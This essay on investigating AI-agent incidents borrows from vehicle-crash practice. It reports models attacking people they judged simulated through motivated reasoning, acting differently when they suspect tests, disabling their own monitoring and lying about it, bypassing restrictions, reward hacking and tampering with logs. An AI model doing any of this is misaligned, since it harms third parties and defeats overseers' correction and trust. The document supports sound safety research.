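Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

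An agent that has been told the facts may still attack for more than one reason. In this invented example, the agent's penalty is 100 for giving up on the task and p × w for attacking, where p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the target is a real person and w is the weight it places on harming one. Investigators have just told the agent that the target is real.

| What was wrong with the agent | w | p while it works | Cost of attacking | What it does |
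|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had misunderstood | 1,000 | 0.95 | 950 | Stops |
| It places too little weight on harm | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | Attacks |
| It reasons its way back to "simulated" | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | Attacks |

A language model contains no such formula, but the example shows that the replay counts against the first row. The replay can't distinguish the second row from the third, because the agent attacks in both.

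Järviniemi and colleagues found considerable evidence for the third, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. One of the most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. For example, models argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the people standing in the way must be part of it.

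All the observed invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An agent that was merely bad at judging evidence should sometimes err in the other direction. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability is a poor explanation.

The belief also grew stronger as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, judged whether anything Mythos 5 had seen since the summary justified this. It found that the new information pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six, and supported a link in only one.

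One complication is that the maintainer really was simulated in the replay, and Mythos 5 might have noticed. It did consider whether its tool results were simulated, but in only 9% of the runs, and most of its arguments concerned the original evidence.

Some attacks fit the second row better. In a broader set of simulations, 60% of Mythos 5's attacks involved no written reasoning about real-world harm, and so no written argument for dismissing it. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may also omit or misrepresent what led to an action. In Tempe, investigators could check the Uber operator's account against electronic records, but AISI had no comparable record of why the model chose to attack.

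### The three questions applied to an agent

Motivated reasoning is difficult to place in the three-question test. The agent's false belief looks like a perception failure, but if the agent holds that belief because it lets the agent finish its task, the failure comes from the agent's goal. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete tasks, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. That would be a specification failure. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

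The second counterfactual question is whether a better planner with the same objective would have avoided the harm. To help answer it, the researchers ran broader simulations, putting eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that each started after several failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope, and classified the reasons given in runs where the model held back. OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others.

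| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

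Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same priorities might have attacked. If so, a better planner would make the outcome worse, which suggests the fault is in the objective. The researchers think increasing capability may partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models.

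Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its reported rate may be too low. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network, but its attacks were outside the scope of the task even in a simulated one. AISI had tested that model before its release and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

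### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that Anthropic's later models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI, however, cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that they were being tested.

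AISI has good reason for doubt. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the broader simulations. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Fewer attacks by the later models would therefore not necessarily mean that they behave better when they don't suspect a test.

But Anthropic could still be right. A model can suspect a test and also have better priorities, and AISI's data do not show how much each contributed. It would help to compare runs in which the same new model showed suspicion with runs in which it did not. If attacks were still rare in the runs without visible suspicion, Anthropic's explanation would be stronger, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

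The disagreement also affects how investigators should treat a model that calls its surroundings simulated. AISI recommends counting bad behaviour in a simulation as evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model correctly identified it as one. However, Mythos 5 also called a real person simulated, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use showed signs of such beliefs.

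### Faulty setups, misread limits and workarounds

Anthropic had already disclosed other incidents in which the test setup was more clearly at fault. In July, it said three of them happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being wrongly told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

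This is a much better case for misunderstanding than AISI's, because the agent had received false information. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the environment rather than a decision by the model to break out. Anthropic's own analysis, as Järviniemi and colleagues summarise it, went further and found that Mythos 5's reasoning was again biased toward treating its targets as simulated. The false instruction explains why the agent began with the wrong belief, but an agent should give up that belief when the evidence changes.

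Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of records with internet access. A second search, of about 481 million, found no more cases as severe. Companies can therefore check an agent's past behaviour on a scale few crash investigators could match, but they may still miss cases if they rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

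On October 9, Anthropic reported on a wider group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An investigator can separate such workarounds from misread limits and faulty setups by asking what would have changed the outcome:

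| Explanation | What the records should show | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup | The agent's instructions or access differed from what the testers intended | Correcting the setup |
| Misread limit | The agent wrongly treated the action as permitted | Stating the limit clearly |
| Workaround | The agent met a restriction and looked for another route | Changing the agent's priorities, or making the restriction impossible to bypass |

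An agent that works around a restriction has detected an obstacle, but it may have mistaken a rule for a technical problem, such as a broken page. The investigator therefore also needs to know how the agent interpreted the obstacle. More than one row can apply to an incident. The four cases from September, for example, involved a faulty setup and, according to Anthropic, biased reasoning.

Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. AISI also no longer provides such access by default in its cyber tests. Like Waymo's restriction on driving near floods, these changes reduce the danger without showing what caused it. AISI rightly argues that test environments should prevent harm however the model behaves, but agents also work outside test environments, often with internet access.

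### OpenAI's cases without an explanation

OpenAI has published reports on misbehaviour by its agents. By September 2026, these included notices on three incidents involving outside organisations, as well as nine shorter misalignment reports, according to the references in Järviniemi and colleagues. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, briefly and independently investigated one of the three incidents.

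On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

That admission is more useful than the blank cause field in Waymo's recall reports, because it makes clear the question is still open. Over-persistence would mean the agents gave too much weight to finishing their work, which is a problem with the objective even if the intention was harmless. But the agents may also have misunderstood what their instructions allowed. OpenAI could investigate this by replaying each case with a clear statement that the instruction did not cover the monitoring. If an agent then left the monitoring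 alone, it had probably misread its permission. A misunderstanding about permission would still not explain the false denial afterwards.

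## What vehicle practice offers investigators of AI agents, and where it falls short

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a full disk, and the agent deletes the live database. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses this example to show that different failures can produce the same command. If the agent was still trying to free up space, it chose a bad action for an authorised objective. If it had abandoned that task and set out to destroy data, its objective had changed.

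The vehicle categories allow a finer division. The table gives four possible explanations for the deleted database.

| Explanation | What happened | Closest failure in a car | What would have saved the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nothing the agent read showed that the database was in use | Perception | Telling the agent |
| Incompetent action | The agent meant to delete old logs but gave the wrong path | Planning or control | A more capable agent |
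| Bad instruction | The company told it to delete all files over 30 days old, which included the database | Specification | A better instruction |
| Unintended objective | The agent had read that the company needed the database, but training had taught it to clear alerts at any cost | None in a hand-written planner | Different training |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, which resemble the stages of a driving system. It divides the possible causes of these errors into system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions, and contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page.

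Their decision-making category includes both misreading what the user wanted and prioritizing the wrong goal, so an investigator who stops at "decision-making error" has not yet determined whether the failure came from the agent's ability or its objective.

### Objectives that nobody wrote

Developers do not write a language model's objectives directly. They reward certain results during training, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. This can go wrong in two ways:

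- Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when the reward is wrong and the model earns it without doing what the developers wanted. A coding agent rewarded whenever its tests pass may learn to delete the failing tests.
- Goal misgeneralisation happens when the reward is right in every training case, but the model learns a different goal that earns the same rewards. The difference appears only in new circumstances.

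In an invented example of goal misgeneralisation, developers train an agent on 10,000 sealed hacking exercises and correctly reward it for retrieving the protected data. Because every obstacle it meets is part of an exercise, the goals "solve the exercise" and "get past whatever is in the way" lead to the same actions until the agent meets an obstacle that is a real person.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives the usual technical terms for this gap. The base objective is what training rewards, and a mesa-objective is one the model has developed internally.

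A hand-written planner that penalises collisions too lightly has a problem much like specification gaming. But it has no separate learned goal, because it minimises the formula its engineers wrote. If the code departs from that formula, it has an ordinary bug that engineers can find by reading the code. With goal misgeneralisation, the developers may have asked for the right behaviour and the model may be capable of it, so neither of ISO's two insufficiencies fits well.

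### Does the agent fail the same way every time?

One way to look for a wrong goal is to run the same task repeatedly. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, while a confused one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement, usually with at least 30 runs per question:

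error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

When an agent can only break a rule or follow it, and breaks it in a fraction p of its runs, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so variance's share of the total is 1 − p. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs after researchers had told it that the maintainer was real, so variance's share was 0, which means complete consistency. With an explicit ban, it continued in three of 25 runs, so the share was 0.88. Those three attacks may have been just as purposeful as the others, so a high share does not rule out a wrong objective.

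A low score does not prove one either, because an agent that misreads the same document the same way every time is also consistent, as is a car with a blind spot.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what the developers intended and what training rewarded, which includes specification gaming. The second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the model does on average, which includes both goal misgeneralisation and any consistent lack of ability. The researchers did not separate the two in their experiments because they believed their tasks had no significant reward errors.

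Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures on science questions, coding and safety tests became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their method is more useful to an investigator than this forecast, because they tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are much less capable than current agents. They also worry that badly specified rewards will become the main problem as models improve.

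Other researchers classify failures by reading the agent's records. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed runs by twelve models. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25 of those, it replaced a documented rule with one of its own, and in 21, its own test showed the violation but it never successfully corrected it. Another 24 runs collapsed, for example into malformed commands. The collapses are failures of ability, but the 21 uncorrected violations are harder to classify because the agent had the information it needed to notice the problem.

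*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a language model to label more than 3,600 failures. Its "alignment" category combines agents that pursued the wrong objective with agents that made up information to finish a task. The model's labels agreed almost perfectly when it repeated the work, but they could be consistently wrong about the cause.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

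Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's car had recorded its classifications and predictions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that agent developers keep the equivalent:

- everything that went into and came out of the model, including its written reasoning
- the same for the surrounding software, such as filters that check the model's output
- what each tool returned, and its state before and after the agent used it
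- a log of changes to training data, feedback, training methods and software for each new version

How long developers keep these records matters as much as what they contain. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic by default stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. If a customer noticed damage two months after an incident, the evidence could be gone. Short storage protects privacy, so the researchers suggest keeping records longer only where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents make financial decisions.

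An agent may also be able to tamper with its records, which Uber's planner could not do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protect the logging system as critical security infrastructure. In practice, the agent should have no way to edit or switch off its own logs. Rein finds that current agents are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour. In one OpenAI case he cites, monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

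### An operating domain for software

A developer could define an agent's operating domain by listing the systems it may reach, the people it may contact and the things it may buy or delete. The developer would also need to record what the agent could actually reach. In the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, the declared domain was an offline simulation, but the agents were connected to the internet.

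Such a boundary is easier to enforce in software than on a road, because a developer can block a network connection, whereas Waymo has to predict where a flood will happen. But it is hard to decide where the boundary should be. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes tests in which agents come across instructions while they work. Some of the instructions help with the user's task and others are unrelated to it, so an agent should neither obey all of them nor ignore all of them. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the comparison but scored relatively low on keeping to the task. Claude Opus 4.7's score on this measure was much closer to its capability.

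### Reporting duties in 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Freshfields lists three kinds of qualifying event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in injury
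- loss of control that causes injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that Illinois has passed a similar law, the first to require third-party audits. The European Union requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for the "chain of events" and a root cause analysis.

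The American thresholds are high. According to KPMG (2026), catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar event in California. The case of the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring comes closer to being reportable, but someone would first have to judge whether the agents' behavior showed a greater catastrophic risk.

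Under California's new rule on test-car failures, whether a company must report also depends on its own view of the cause. NHTSA's crash order is a better model because it doesn't have this condition. A comparable rule for agents would require a report whenever an agent acted on a system or person outside its declared domain.

According to FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, but the RAISE Act does not. Such protection might have encouraged someone at Cruise to tell regulators sooner about the dragging.

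### Replays and repairs

To repeat an incident with one fact changed, investigators need the same model, settings, surrounding software and tool responses. A developer that deletes an old model destroys the equivalent of the crashed car. Investigators also have to run the replay many times, because an agent that misbehaves in half its runs has a 50% chance of behaving well in a single replay, but only a 3% chance of behaving well in five straight replays.

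The same applies to checking a repair. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that responds to an agent's mistake by writing a new rule, and measures whether the rule prevents the same incident in later runs. This is a sensible minimum, but a rule that blocks one deletion command could pass this test even if the agent would empty the database another way. The developer should also vary the task, the tools and the obstacle, and record how often the agent has a chance to misbehave.

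Developers also make several changes at once, as Uber did after Tempe. Ezell and colleagues report that after OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it wrote that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem in combination. To find the cause of such a failure, investigators need versions of the model with each change removed, and versions with combinations of changes removed if no single removal fixes the problem.

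### Investigators who depend on permission

METR does some of what the NTSB does for crashes, but relies on agreements with developers instead of legal powers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to raw model reasoning and other non-public information. According to a Japanese news article by Akinai (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools in October as its own risk assessment team, and had no power to veto publication of their risk analysis.

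Anthropic could still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers still have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

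In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Outside review can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. Anthropic found the records containing its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material to share with METR. Such reviews work only if the developer agrees on access before an incident, keeps its records searchable and lets the investigators choose which tests to run.

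### Safety cases without a fixed threshold

AI developers have started to write documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk that a model might act against its developer's interests or instructions. They called it a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk meets a level set in advance. This is candid, but without a preset level to check against, investigators have less to test after an incident.

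Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a clearer structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.

An investigator could match an incident to one of these claims. Evidence that an agent had concealed a dangerous skill, for instance, would count against the first. But a single incident can rarely refute a claim that something is "unlikely". Cotra complains more broadly that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A developer could help by stating what observation would make it withdraw each claim.

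Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic requested no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

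A safety argument based on an AI agent's limited ability gets weaker with each more capable model. A carmaker would have a similar problem if its cars were safe only because they could not go faster than 10 mph.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI developers have understood safety cases and recommends borrowing more from established safety engineering. Its worked example includes deceptive alignment, in which a model whose goal differs from the intended one behaves as intended to avoid correction. If developers treated this as a hazard, they would have to explain how they would detect it and what would limit the damage if they failed to.

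### What does not transfer

Driving can be judged by outside standards, such as traffic law and the conduct of a careful driver, but an agent's task often depends on what its user wanted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that what the user wanted can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an incident, people can easily choose whichever meaning suits them. The paper argues that investigators should judge an agent against a target fixed beforehand, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Before the agent starts, the developer therefore has to record what it is allowed to do.

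An agent's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. *ConflictBench* (2026) uses it to judge whether an agent that failed to rescue a person was unable to or put itself first. This works only if the reasoning reflects what led to the action. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating before doing it, but also research showing that models penalised for such reasoning can learn to hide it. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that Claude Opus 4 was doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not have revealed.

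Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which makes replays and checks on repairs less reliable. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. An agent can also give a false account of what it did, as one of OpenAI's agents did about its monitoring, so investigators should check its explanation against records it could not alter.

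But learned driving systems already share some of the problems described in these objections. They can learn a rule that nobody wrote, as the network in the rolling-stop example did. They may also drive differently in a simulator because its images look different from real ones. Investigators of AI agents also need to ask the kind of questions NHTSA asked about Tesla's training examples.

But a driving network does not write explanations of its actions or choose which tools to use. Vehicle investigators also still have traffic law as an outside standard, because a red light means stop whatever the company intended. Investigators of an AI agent may first have to establish what the rule was.
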